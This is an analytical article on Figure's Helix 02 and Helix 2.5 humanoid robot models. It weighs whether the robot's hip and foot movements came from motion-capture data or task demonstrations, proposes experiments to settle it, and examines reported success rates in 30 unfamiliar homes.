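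These are good reasons not to copy recordings rigidly, but a controller can learn to depart from them. RGMT gives less weight to targets that don't fit the robot's current movement. This helped most where the recordings were hardest to follow:

| Source of movement | Success with this feature | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 98.3% | 89.8% |
| Video | 94.6% | 76.7% |
| Contact with the ground | 90.1% | 73.2% |

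Ma and colleagues also made some simulated robots start in random, unstable poses and learn to stand up. Without this practice, success on movements with ground contact fell from 90.1% to 70.5%, while the other results hardly changed. A robot can therefore learn in simulation what its recordings don't show. BFM-Zero offers another way to handle gaps in the recordings. It uses human motion more loosely, so the policy can choose its own movement and still earn the reward for resembling people.

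Starting with human motion also makes practical sense. Tairan He notes that stairs, doors, tools and shelves suit human reach and height, so a robot with a similar body can use them without changes to the building. Human movement is likely to work in a kitchen, though it won't always be the best solution for the robot.

### What this means for S0

S0 has 10 million parameters, which is within the range researchers have tested. SONIC's smallest network had about an eighth as many and still followed 98.0% of unfamiliar clips. Humanoid-GPT's 5.7-million-parameter version had an error of 43 mm, close to the 41 mm of its 80.4-million-parameter version. A larger S0 might fail less often on difficult movements, but its size is no reason to doubt that it could learn a wide range of them.

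Figure has a reason to keep S0's network small, because it must run quickly. SONIC's largest network, with 42 million parameters, takes one to two milliseconds per step on its robot's onboard computer, which is fast enough for SONIC's 50 updates a second. S0 has only one millisecond per step, so SONIC's largest network would be too slow for it on the same computer.

The 1,000 hours are also a plausible amount of training data, and probably more than S0 needs for ordinary walking and reaching. If Humanoid-GPT's results applied to S0, training on 100 equally varied hours instead of 1,000 would increase failures by about a fifth. The actual increase could be quite different, because Figure's robot is larger than the G1 and S0 runs 20 times as often as SONIC. The variety of the recordings matters more than their total length, and Figure has disclosed only that they are diverse. In a kitchen,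 a few hours of people nudging drawers and lifting things with their feet could help more than hundreds of hours of walking, particularly if the recordings included the objects.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) question in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* whether a controller like S0 should need a target for every joint. They argue that a task usually specifies where a hand or foot must be at a few key moments, and that the layer above shouldn't have to plan all the movement in between. Their controller accepts such partial targets and works out the rest of the posture and footwork itself. With that design, human motion data could help determine how the robot shifts its weight to bring a foot under a door. In Helix 02, S1 supplies a target for every joint, which leaves S0 less freedom to choose a humanlike way to move.

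## Did the hip and foot movements come from the motion recordings?

In Futurism's report on the kitchen video, Tangermann attributed these "human-like flourishes" to motion-captured training data. Figure makes a narrower claim. It writes in the introduction to its launch post that "All results are enabled by System 0", the layer that learned from human motion. Much later, under the heading "Making use of the whole body", it lists the hip and foot movements among the things the kitchen video demonstrates, but it doesn't trace either movement to a recording.

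The word "enabled" is also weak evidence that the movements came from the recordings. S0 drives the joints in everything the robot does, so it also enabled the other results in the same post, such as pushing exactly 5 ml out of a syringe and picking a single pill out of a box. That is little reason to think the motion recordings showed people using syringes.

Futurism's claim conflates why the movement looks human with why the robot made that movement. A robot could close a drawer with its hip but move stiffly, or move just like a person but use only its hands.

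### Why the movement looks human

The recordings S0 trained on are a good explanation for the style of the hip and foot movements, since S0 practised reproducing human movement. Similarly, in DeepMimic's ball-throwing experiment, the character got its pitching style from a recording and learned to hit the target through a separate reward.

Figure does use motion capture. Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, from spring 2026, reports employees walking around the campus in full spandex suits. Chief executive Brett Adcock told the interviewer that the company was doing "joint-level tracking" and other data collection to learn from people. The tour took place after Helix 02's release, so it doesn't show that S0's 1,000 hours came from those suits. But it makes the press's term more reasonable than it looked in January.

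The style could also have come from the data that taught S1 its tasks. If a person in a tracking suit steered the robot's whole body through the kitchen, the recorded poses would be close to that person's own, and S1 would learn to output poses that were already humanlike before S0 acted on them. Sourcery mentions that Figure's data operation also serves "image-conditioned action policies", which are networks that choose actions from camera images. That describes S1, because S0 received no images. Futurism could therefore be right about motion capture even if the recordings that trained S0 did not influence the drawer movement.

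The speed of the hip and foot movements is weak evidence of where they came from. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes training task policies for the humanoid Atlas on teleoperated demonstrations. The company could usually run the trained policies 1.5 to 2 times faster than the demonstrations without much effect on performance, so a brisk hip bump might have come from a slower, more careful demonstration.

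Some of the movement that looks natural may not come from recordings of people. During the tour, one of Figure's engineers listed friction, gravity and external forces among the conditions the team varies in simulation. A newer version of the controller can hobble to a charging station after a knee motor fails, which it is unlikely to have learned from recordings of healthy people. The robot's steadiness against a drawer could similarly come more from training with simulated forces than from any recording.

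The choice to push with the hip also adds to the impression of humanlike movement. Even a clumsy hip push would probably have looked human to viewers, because robots rarely make one.

### Four ways to explain the choice

The first possibility, suggested by Futurism's wording, is that S0's recordings included people nudging drawers and lifting things with their feet, and the robot learned to do the same. But S0 had no camera images, so if it had started the movement, the robot should sometimes swing its hip when there is nothing to push. Hip pushes should also appear in new tasks without new task data, because every task uses the same S0. The robot could have learned from the recordings when to use its hip or foot only if Figure had also used them, with camera images attached, to train S1.

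Alternatively, the movements may have been in S1's task demonstrations. When the robot's hands were full, an operator would close the drawer with its hip, and S1 would learn to do the same when it received similar images. If so, the robot should be fairly repetitive. It should use the same hip on the same drawer at the same stage of the job, and it shouldn't use its hip on a fridge door unless someone had shown it that or something similar.

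S1 might instead have combined skills it learned separately. Perhaps the kitchen demonstrations showed hands closing drawers, and another task showed the robot pushing something with its body. In that case the robot should close drawers in more varied ways, using an elbow or a thigh in some runs and failing in others, and it should also use these methods on furniture that nobody had demonstrated.

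Robots do recombine skills on a small scale. On the podcast Automated (2026), Andrew Barry describes a robot that had learned to pick up a bag with its left hand and shake it. The robot then performed the same action with its right hand, and Barry recalls the team's reaction as "We never taught it to do that". Using a hip instead of a hand is a much bigger step because it changes the stance, the point of contact and the way the robot balances.

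The last candidate is general knowledge. S2 in the first Helix was a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet, where people sometimes shut drawers with their hips. Figure reported that the first Helix picked up a toy cactus when told to "Pick up the desert item". But S2's knowledge only identified the object, and S1 had already learned to grasp things from demonstrations. S2 might similarly represent the idea of using a hip, but the robot could act on that idea only if S1 had learned to turn it into leg and torso positions. If general knowledge did drive the choice, the robot should be able to carry out an unfamiliar request such as "close the drawer without using your hands".

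### What is known about the task data

Figure has described the first Helix's training in some detail. The 500 or so hours of teleoperated behaviour came from several robots and several operators. A separate vision-language model then watched clips from the robots' cameras and wrote the instruction that would have produced each action. Figure trained S2 and S1 together on these pairs with what it calls "a standard regression loss". The usual form of such a loss is

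$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - \pi_\theta(o, g) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $a$ is the operator's action, $o$ is what the robot sensed, $g$ is the instruction and $\pi_\theta(o, g)$ is the network's prediction. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the average of what operators did in that situation:

$$\pi^*(o, g) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid o, g]$$

The formula does not reward the robot for closing a drawer, so the network cannot discover a hip push by trial and error and keep it because it worked. S0 did learn by trial and error, but Figure describes its goal as tracking human motion, which is also unrelated to closing drawers.

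The second consequence is that when demonstrations differ, the network learns a blend of them. Suppose that in identical situations operators moved the pelvis 30 cm towards the drawer in 20% of the demonstrations and kept it still in the rest. The average movement is 6 cm, which is too short for the hip to reach the drawer. Real situations are rarely identical, since an operator who plans to use a hand will usually have put something down first, and the network can use that difference to tell the cases apart. Still, a full hip push is easier to learn if operators did it consistently.

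Figure has found consistency valuable elsewhere. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that, in an earlier parcel-sorting system, an S1 model trained on a curated set of demonstrations had 40% better throughput than one trained on an uncurated set, even though the curated set was a third smaller.

Figure has not published how many hours of task data Helix 02's S1 received, whether the training still used a regression loss, or how the kitchen task was recorded. It also hasn't said whether the demonstrations included hip or foot movements.

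Two reports on Helix 2.5, the model that followed in September 2026, partly describe how Helix 02 was trained. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed Korean account of the release, Park (2026) explains that Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model and learned from data gathered in the places where it would work. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the same two facts and lists the dishwasher task among those that depended on such local data.

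So S1 was probably trained on data collected in the kitchen in the video, quite possibly with the same drawer and dishwasher. Operators repeating the job there would have reached the drawer with their hands full many times.

Recording the movements would also have taken little time. A hundred run-throughs of the four-minute task at the robot's pace would take less than seven hours. The published systems that learned to press a pedal with a foot needed 40 and 200 demonstrations.

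Adcock has described Figure's approach in similar terms. Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, an account of a visit to the company in early 2026, quotes him as saying that "If you can teleoperate the robot to do a task", the network can learn it. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), which summarises an interview from February 2026, reports him saying that Helix 02 could do laundry or other housework if Figure had enough data on those tasks. He also said that teleoperation alone won't supply enough data, and that the data has to match the Helix models' sensor inputs and the actions they output. Data from a teleoperated robot matches automatically, because it comes from the robot's own palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joints, whereas a person in a spandex suit would need extra equipment to record matching data.

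The hip and foot movements could also have come from video of people. In September 2025, Figure announced that Helix was learning from first-person video recorded in homes, and that it could find its way around a room after training on that video alone, without robot demonstrations. In that experiment, the network output a walking speed and direction. Footage of somebody closing a drawer while holding plates might teach a network that drawers can be closed without hands, but it wouldn't contain the leg and pelvis positions that S1 needs.

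Figure's much larger video collection, Index, came too late to account for the movements in the kitchen video. Figure unveiled Index in August 2026 and said it had been building the collection for four months, so the work began well after that video.

### The living room and the bedroom

Later demonstrations show Helix 02 using other parts of its body when it needs its hands for something else, as it did in the kitchen. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from March 2026, the robot tucks a container under one arm so that both hands are free to pick up toys. It also holds a towel under its arm while it moves between jobs, and at one point whips the towel over its shoulder.

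In the bedroom video, two robots tidy a room together in under two minutes, and one opens a pedal bin with its foot. Figure describes this as using the foot "as an end-effector", the robotics term for the part that acts on an object, normally a hand. We can learn a bit less about choice from the pedal than from the dishwasher door, because pedals are made for feet.

Figure says the robot learned both sets of skills "just by adding new data", with no new algorithms for the living room and no change to the core algorithm for the bedroom. In the living-room post, the company also says the system "learns the strategies directly from data".

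Figure doesn't specify what the new data in 2026 was. It was most likely for the upper layers, though it could have been more human motion for S0. Figure had used almost the same words in September 2025, when the first Helix learned to load a dishwasher: "No new algorithms, no special-case engineering, just new data". Helix had no S0 then, so that data must have been for the upper layers.

Figure needed new data for the arm and the pedal, so S0's recordings weren't enough to make the robot use its whole body when its hands were busy. It is harder to rule out that S1 recombined behaviors from the new data. That data may have shown the robot carrying a container under its arm in one room, and S1 may have applied that to another. Neither post gives enough detail to tell.

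### The likeliest explanation

The evidence fairly strongly favours the task demonstrations as the source of the hip and foot movements. Someone probably used the robot's hip to close that drawer and its foot to lift that door many times before the video was filmed.

Before Helix 02, Figure's parcel-sorting robots gently patted down plastic mailers to flatten the wrinkles, which helps the barcode scanner. Figure's *Scaling Helix* lists this among "subtle behaviors learned from demonstration", though a viewer could easily take it for understanding or for a habit picked up from recordings of people.

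The first Helix video shows an even closer precedent. Two robots putting away groceries also closed a drawer and the refrigerator door, though nobody had asked them to. According to The Robot Report, Figure said this demonstrated the completeness of the training actions. The robots closed the drawer because closing it was part of what they had learned.

Figure doesn't say that the robot worked out these movements for itself, which also suggests that it didn't. When the first Helix could pick up thousands of unfamiliar objects, the company put the word "Emergent" in the heading. A robot that worked out for itself how to shut a drawer with its hip would have been bigger news, yet Figure listed the movement alongside passing objects from hand to hand. This is weaker evidence than the precedents, because companies leave things out for many reasons.

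Helix 2.5 learned from far more human behaviour than Helix 02, but Park notes that Figure still trained it separately for each of its three chores, on task data from other locations. The older model probably needed at least as much task-specific training for a movement as unusual as a hip push.

All of this evidence is indirect, and almost all of it comes from Figure. Nobody outside the company has described the demonstrations for the kitchen task. Recombination remains a real possibility, particularly in a mild form, such as when an operator has shown the hip push on a neighbouring drawer. General knowledge could have helped S2 recognise that the drawer was open, but it doesn't explain the movement itself well. S0's recordings are the least likely source of the choice of movement, though they are probably the main reason the movement looked so natural.

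### Tests that would decide it

Figure could answer most of the question without training anything, by searching the kitchen demonstrations and counting the hip pushes and foot lifts. If it finds dozens, the robot was almost certainly copying them; if it finds none, S1 must have combined other skills or drawn on S2's general knowledge. The search might take an afternoon if Figure still labels its clips automatically, as it did for the first Helix.

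Retraining would give a firmer answer. Figure already has a good model for this in its Helix 2.5 experiment, which compared two versions with the same architecture, training settings and task data, and changed only whether the network had first trained on Index. The same approach could isolate each possible source of the hip push:

| Source of the choice | Hip and foot examples removed from S1's data | S0 retrained without human motion | S2 started without internet training |
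|---|---|---|---|
| S0's recordings | Robot still uses its hip | Stops | Still uses it |
| Task demonstrations | Stops | Still uses it, perhaps less naturally | Still uses it |
| Recombined skills | Still uses it | Still uses it | Still uses it |
| General knowledge | Still uses it | Still uses it | Stops |

The first experiment would be the most informative. To keep the amount of data the same, Figure should replace the removed examples with ones in which the operator puts a dish down and closes the drawer by hand. The experiment wouldn't need many runs. If the retrained robot never used its hip in 20 attempts, its true rate of hip use would be below about 14% with 95% confidence. If the original robot used its hip nearly every time, that difference would show that the hip movement depended on the removed examples.

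Retraining S0 without human recordings is trickier. It is possible, since Agility's controller learned from random targets instead, but S1 learned to work with the old S0 and might perform worse with a new one for reasons unrelated to drawers. The humanlike style could also come from the demonstrations. If operators steered the robot through the old S0, or wore suits that recorded their own posture, S1's targets would remain humanlike after S0 was retrained. To find out how much of the style comes from S0, Figure would have to record the demonstrations again with the new controller and ask people to compare the results.

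Removing S2's internet training might leave the robot unable to follow instructions at all, so a fair test would first check that it could still close the drawer with a free hand. Helix 2.5 partly avoids this problem because Figure trained it from random weights on Index alone. If it ever shuts a drawer with its hip, a pretrained vision-language model can't be the reason.

Another test would be to take a dish out of the robot's hand just before it reaches the drawer. Figure writes that the robot uses its hip when "its hands are occupied", but if operators always used the hip at this step, S1 may have learned to do so whether or not a hand is free. If the robot still swung its hip with an empty hand near the handle, it would be repeating a step from its demonstrations.

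## How well does the behaviour hold up outside the filmed kitchen?

The kitchen video shows that Helix 02 completed the dishwasher task at least once. The Decoder noted that the dishes were plastic, that there was no error rate or attempt count, and that it was unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout.

The number of attempts matters because a robot can succeed on camera and still fail most of the time. Suppose each of the 61 actions has the same chance of success and a single failure spoils the run:

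| Success per action | Chance of completing all 61 | Average attempts per complete run |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 4% | 23 |

Even 23 attempts at four minutes each would take only about an hour and a half, plus the time to put the dishes back. Figure says the robot can recover from some mistakes, which would improve its odds of finishing the job. But the video alone can't show whether the robot nearly always succeeds or rarely does.

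Plastic dishes make the task easier, mainly because ceramic and glass can break when a robot drops them or squeezes them against a rack. The lower weight of plastic probably matters little. Four ceramic plates might weigh 2.4 kg, and holding them 35 cm in front of its body would move a 60 kg robot's centre of mass forwards by only 1.4 cm. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, questioned why Figure had shown only plastic tableware. Adcock responded with a video of a robot handling glassware, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication GeekPark (极客公园). The video addresses the objection about materials but doesn't show how often the robot breaks glassware.

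The layout is a bigger uncertainty because Helix 02 learned its tasks from data gathered where it would work. In another kitchen, the drawer might be 10 cm lower and meet the robot's thigh instead of its hip, or a cabinet might leave no room for the step needed for the push. Epoch AI found that most robot demonstrations depend on training for specific tasks in specific settings, and advised, "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed."

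### Was someone steering the robot?

After Figure released its living-room video in March 2026, Elon Musk asked on X, "Autonomously or remotely operated?" Adcock replied, "Fully autonomous". The exchange appears in a news item on the brokerage site Webull. Musk's company Tesla is developing a competing humanoid, Optimus, so neither man is a neutral judge.

If a person had been steering the robot in the kitchen, that person would have chosen to push with the hip, and much of the humanlike style could have been theirs too. Figure has denied that anyone was steering in either video, and there is no good evidence that its denials are false. However, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock, reports that nobody has independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations.

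Musk returned to the subject on 18 November 2026, claiming that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He gave the example of a robot that could not find an apple after someone moved the table. Five days later, Adcock answered with a 41-second video in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple. Someone then moves the table, and the robot locates the apple again. Modern Robotics quotes him calling the demonstration "zero shot and fully autonomous". The clip is a reasonable reply to Musk's example, because a robot replaying fixed movements would have reached for the old position. It provides much less evidence about whether a robot could push a drawer shut in an unfamiliar room.

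### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure published much better evidence on 17 September 2026, although it concerns a later model and different chores. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robots running Helix 2.5 tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. Adcock (2026) wrote in the announcement thread that the robots were working "without any new training".

Figure did no new training for those homes, but it had already trained the model on each of the three chores, using data from other places. It calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and the objects the robot handled were new to the model. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Park describes how Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, used an AI model to check that they didn't appear in the task data, and then had people review the result. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged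 to the homes.

Figure started with one model pretrained on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, and made a separate final version for each chore. The towel version therefore didn't have to make beds, but it had to work in all 30 homes without adjustment. Figure didn't use results from the homes to choose which versions to test.

Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels without controlling how they creased, or messed up the bedding. The robot then had to finish the whole job:

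| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | Put all 13 to 15 in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Towels | Fold all four and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Bed | Place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet near the head of the bed, and flatten the duvet | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet |

Trials received no partial credit. A trial failed if the robot folded a towel well but left it outside the basket, or if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the evaluation as blind. That normally means the judges didn't know which version of the model they were watching, which is useful when they have to make subjective decisions, such as whether a duvet is flat.

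### What pretraining on Index changed

Figure ran the same test with a second set of models that had never trained on Index. They had the same network design, training settings and task data, but started from random weights. Park copied these counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
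| Beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, and press reports such as *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) repeat that number. The counts work out to 8.3%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Chance also couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 202 successes. The exact rate is less certain than 420 trials might suggest, because each home hosted several trials, and a difficult bed or slippery table could affect every trial that used it. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 56% would run from about 52% to 61%, but the true interval is probably wider.

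Whole-task scoring also makes the chores hard to compare. Toys had the lowest success rate, but each trial gave the robot 13 to 15 chances to fail. If every item has the same independent chance of success, that chance is

$$p_{\text{item}} = p_{\text{task}}^{1/n}$$

where $p_{\text{task}}$ is the success rate for the whole chore and $n$ is the number of items. With 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the chore means about 94% per toy. With four towels, 62% means about 89% per towel. By this measure, the robot was better at picking up toys than at folding towels.

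Without Index, the same calculation gives success rates of 81% per toy and 54% per towel. Pretraining therefore cut the estimated failure rate for a single toy from 19% to 6%, which raised the success rate for a whole room eightfold. These estimates are approximate, because a robot that can't reach under one sofa may miss several toys at once. But they show how a moderate improvement at each step can look dramatic when the robot has to get every step right.

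智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a published clip in which the robot missed its last item, changed its angle and tried again. The robot tidied that room in about a minute and a half, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Epoch AI considers speed a smaller obstacle than transfer to new settings, because a household robot can work while its owner is out.

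Adcock also posted four hours of footage, far more than a typical robot demonstration provides, but it can't include every trial at normal speed. If the other successful towel trials took as long as the one in the clip, those 87 alone would fill more than seven hours. Viewers can check that the robot worked in many different rooms, but they can't recount all 420 results.

### What the test says about Helix 02

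The 8% comes from a comparison of models that started from random weights. It is not Helix 02's success rate in an unfamiliar home, because Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model and may already have been able to recognise a towel, for example. Figure's experiment compares Index with no pretraining, so it doesn't measure how much better Index is than the pretraining that Helix 02 had.

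A fairer test would be to train Helix 02's starting model on the same task data and try it in the same 30 homes. Its result would probably fall between 8% and 56%.

Figure did compare a Helix 02 policy, trained on data from its test location, with Helix 2.5 on the same task in the unfamiliar homes. According to 华尔街见闻, Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much adaptation data. Figure summarises this as half the cost of specifying a behaviour and 30 times the range of places.

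This comparison gives a rare hint about Helix 02's reliability. Helix 2.5 completed between 40% and 67% of trials, depending on the chore. If Helix 02's rate was comparable, it failed at least a third of the time, even in a place it had trained for. Its failure rate with the dishwasher may have been different, because the tasks differ and Figure may have collected more data for its launch video. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that Helix 02 succeeded nearly every time in the kitchen.

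The comparison covers only one familiar site, so it also doesn't show how far Helix 02's performance would drop elsewhere. A Helix 02 robot might shut a similar drawer in another kitchen if its cameras saw much the same scene. It might instead walk to where the drawer was in the first kitchen. The training method is a reason for caution about other kitchens until the robot has been tested in one.

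### Video of people doing chores

Index and S0's motion recordings both come from people, but a robot can learn different things from them. Figure trained S0 on body movement without camera images, so S0 couldn't learn that an open drawer is a reason to shift weight onto one leg. A video of someone putting away plates can show the open drawer, the full hands and what the person does next, so a model can learn from it what to do as well as how to move.

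The first Helix learned to find its way around a room from first-person video collected in Project Go-Big, a simpler version of this idea. Figure partnered with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, and recorded people going about their activities in some of them. After training, the robot could follow commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table".

First-person video suits navigation because the camera's path through the room largely shows how the wearer moved. When a person walks around a table, software can convert the changing images into a speed and direction. A hip push is much harder to recover because the camera rarely shows the wearer's pelvis.

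Index expanded data collection beyond Brookfield's homes to include anyone with a phone. Figure built an app that lets people upload videos of themselves cooking, cleaning or working in restaurants, factories and offices. When the company announced Index in August 2026, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app, 44,000 were using it each week, and Figure had paid contributors $15 million. Households can also book a contributor to do their chores. Figure had previously tried buying data but found that vendors couldn't supply enough with the quality and variety it wanted.

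The uploads go through five stages:

1. Automatic filters reject videos with technical or visual faults, or with unsuitable content.
2. People check samples from each contributor for attempts to cheat the filters.
3. Software removes clips that are too similar to ones already in the collection.
4. Quotas and automatic grouping stop common activities from dominating.
5. Software writes captions at several levels of detail.

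For every 1,000 hours, Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. It has never published comparable counts for S0's 1,000 hours. None of the five stages turns video into joint positions or robot actions. That conversion must happen elsewhere, and Figure's announcement doesn't explain it.

Index is also far larger than S0's training collection. At launch, people were uploading 30 minutes of video to Index every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, it received as many hours as S0's entire collection in 33 minutes. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that by November Index held 37.5 million videos, had 210,000 weekly uploaders and was receiving 81 minutes of data every second. Figure still takes data from 51 outside producers, but Koetsier reports that it now gets more from its own collection than from all of them combined.

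These figures are for incoming video before filtering, and an hour of video gives less precise information about the body than an hour of motion capture. Still, there is so much of it that Index probably contains examples of rare household habits. If one hour in 10,000 included somebody closing a drawer or door with a hip, a day's uploads would contain about four such hours. It is uncertain whether a model could learn a working hip push from those examples.

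Figure says that none of the three tested chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for pretraining. 华尔街见闻 takes this to mean that the model learned from a broad range of behaviour instead of practising those chores repeatedly. But 1.90% of one day's uploads at the August rate would be about 820 hours, more than the first Helix's entire set of robot demonstrations. The low share therefore doesn't rule out that the model benefited mainly from watching people fold towels and make beds. Figure could test this by removing those chores from Index and retraining the model.

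### Will more video keep helping?

Figure also trained four models of the same size on different amounts of Index data. Each set after the first included the one before it and was twice as large. After giving all four models the same task training, the company measured how well each predicted the robot's next action. The error fell smoothly with each doubling of the video data.

Figure used the three smaller models to predict the error of the largest before training it. 极客公园 reports that the prediction missed by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models. If the error had fallen from 1.00 to 0.80, for example, the prediction would have been off by about 0.001. The forecast was very accurate, though it extended only one doubling beyond the data.

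The result concerns prediction error, but a household cares whether the towels end up in the basket. Figure has published success rates with and without Index, but not for the four amounts of video. Success might keep rising as prediction error steadily falls, or the robot might run into problems that better prediction of human-guided actions doesn't solve, such as a hand that can't grip thin fabric. So the 56% can't simply be extended along the same curve.

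Generalist, another robotics company, reported in 2025 that its GEN-0 model improved predictably with more pretraining data, larger model size and more computing power. In motion tracking, by contrast, extra recordings helped less once a collection covered most kinds of movement. Index may be further from that point because it has to cover objects and rooms as well as bodies.

### Does Helix 2.5 still use S0?

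Figure probably kept S0 or a close successor in Helix 2.5, but the available accounts don't confirm this. 华尔街见闻 describes the release at length without mentioning S0. It reports that Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights using only Index, which could suggest that the company had dropped the motion recordings.

This probably applies only to the network that interprets images and chooses actions. A humanoid still needs something to adjust its balance many times a second, and the forces required are hard to learn from uploaded video. Figure had also shown an updated S0 climbing a ladder only a month earlier, so it would have been surprising to replace it so soon.

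If Figure did keep S0, both sides of the Index comparison probably used it, since the company says it changed only the pretraining. The jump from 8% to 56% would then not be due to S0's motion recordings. Both sets of robots could balance and walk, but those without Index usually failed to finish the chore. This fits Helix 02's design, which handles balance and walking separately from the task itself.

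Success in the test depended on where the toys, towels and bedding ended up, not on whether the robot used its hip or foot. So a robot could have earned full marks while using its legs only to walk, crouch and stand.

Some whole-body behaviour did carry over to the new homes. When a robot was badly placed, it sometimes stepped back and changed its stance, or walked around to the other side of the bed. 华尔街见闻 says Figure sees such recovery as an important effect of pretraining on Index. These adjustments resemble the step a robot would need before pushing a drawer with its hip, but they involve no forceful contact with the hip or foot, so they are only partial evidence that such a push would work in another kitchen.

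### Rivals' objections

Two people from competing companies criticised the Helix 2.5 results soon after their release, 极客公园 reported. One of them, Zhao, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to handle new situations. He considered the 183 failures more important than the 237 successes because a home may contain fragile objects, children and pets.

Sunday Robotics had reported that its system, ACT-2, folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is far above Figure's 62%, but the robots, fabrics and conditions differed, so the gap doesn't show which company has the better model. It does suggest that current robots can fold more reliably than Figure's did.

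Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder and former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon, welcomed Figure's decision to publish its success rate. But he said the numbers proved that imitation learning, which trains a robot to copy demonstrated actions, doesn't generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time.

That definition combines two problems that Figure's data can't separate. A robot may fail to fold towels in an unfamiliar home because the home is unfamiliar, or because it often fails at folding towels anywhere. To tell which, Figure would need to test the same final versions of the models in homes that supplied their training data. If they completed 95% of chores there, the drop to 56% in unfamiliar homes would support Ensslen. If they also completed 56% there, the models would be generalising very well but unreliable in both settings.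 The comparison with Helix 02 at a familiar site is some evidence for the second possibility, but it used a different model.

Zhao's objection is harder to answer. Even 极客公园, which called the result a clear advance, thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Ordinary homes may be darker and more crowded, and their owners will ask for several jobs in a row. With a 56% success rate per job, a robot would complete five in a row about 6% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a success rate of about 98% per job.

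In a podcast published on 16 November 2026, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months", though he stressed that he couldn't promise it. According to Modern Robotics, he also said that consumer sales would begin only once Figure had proved the robot safe and reliable.
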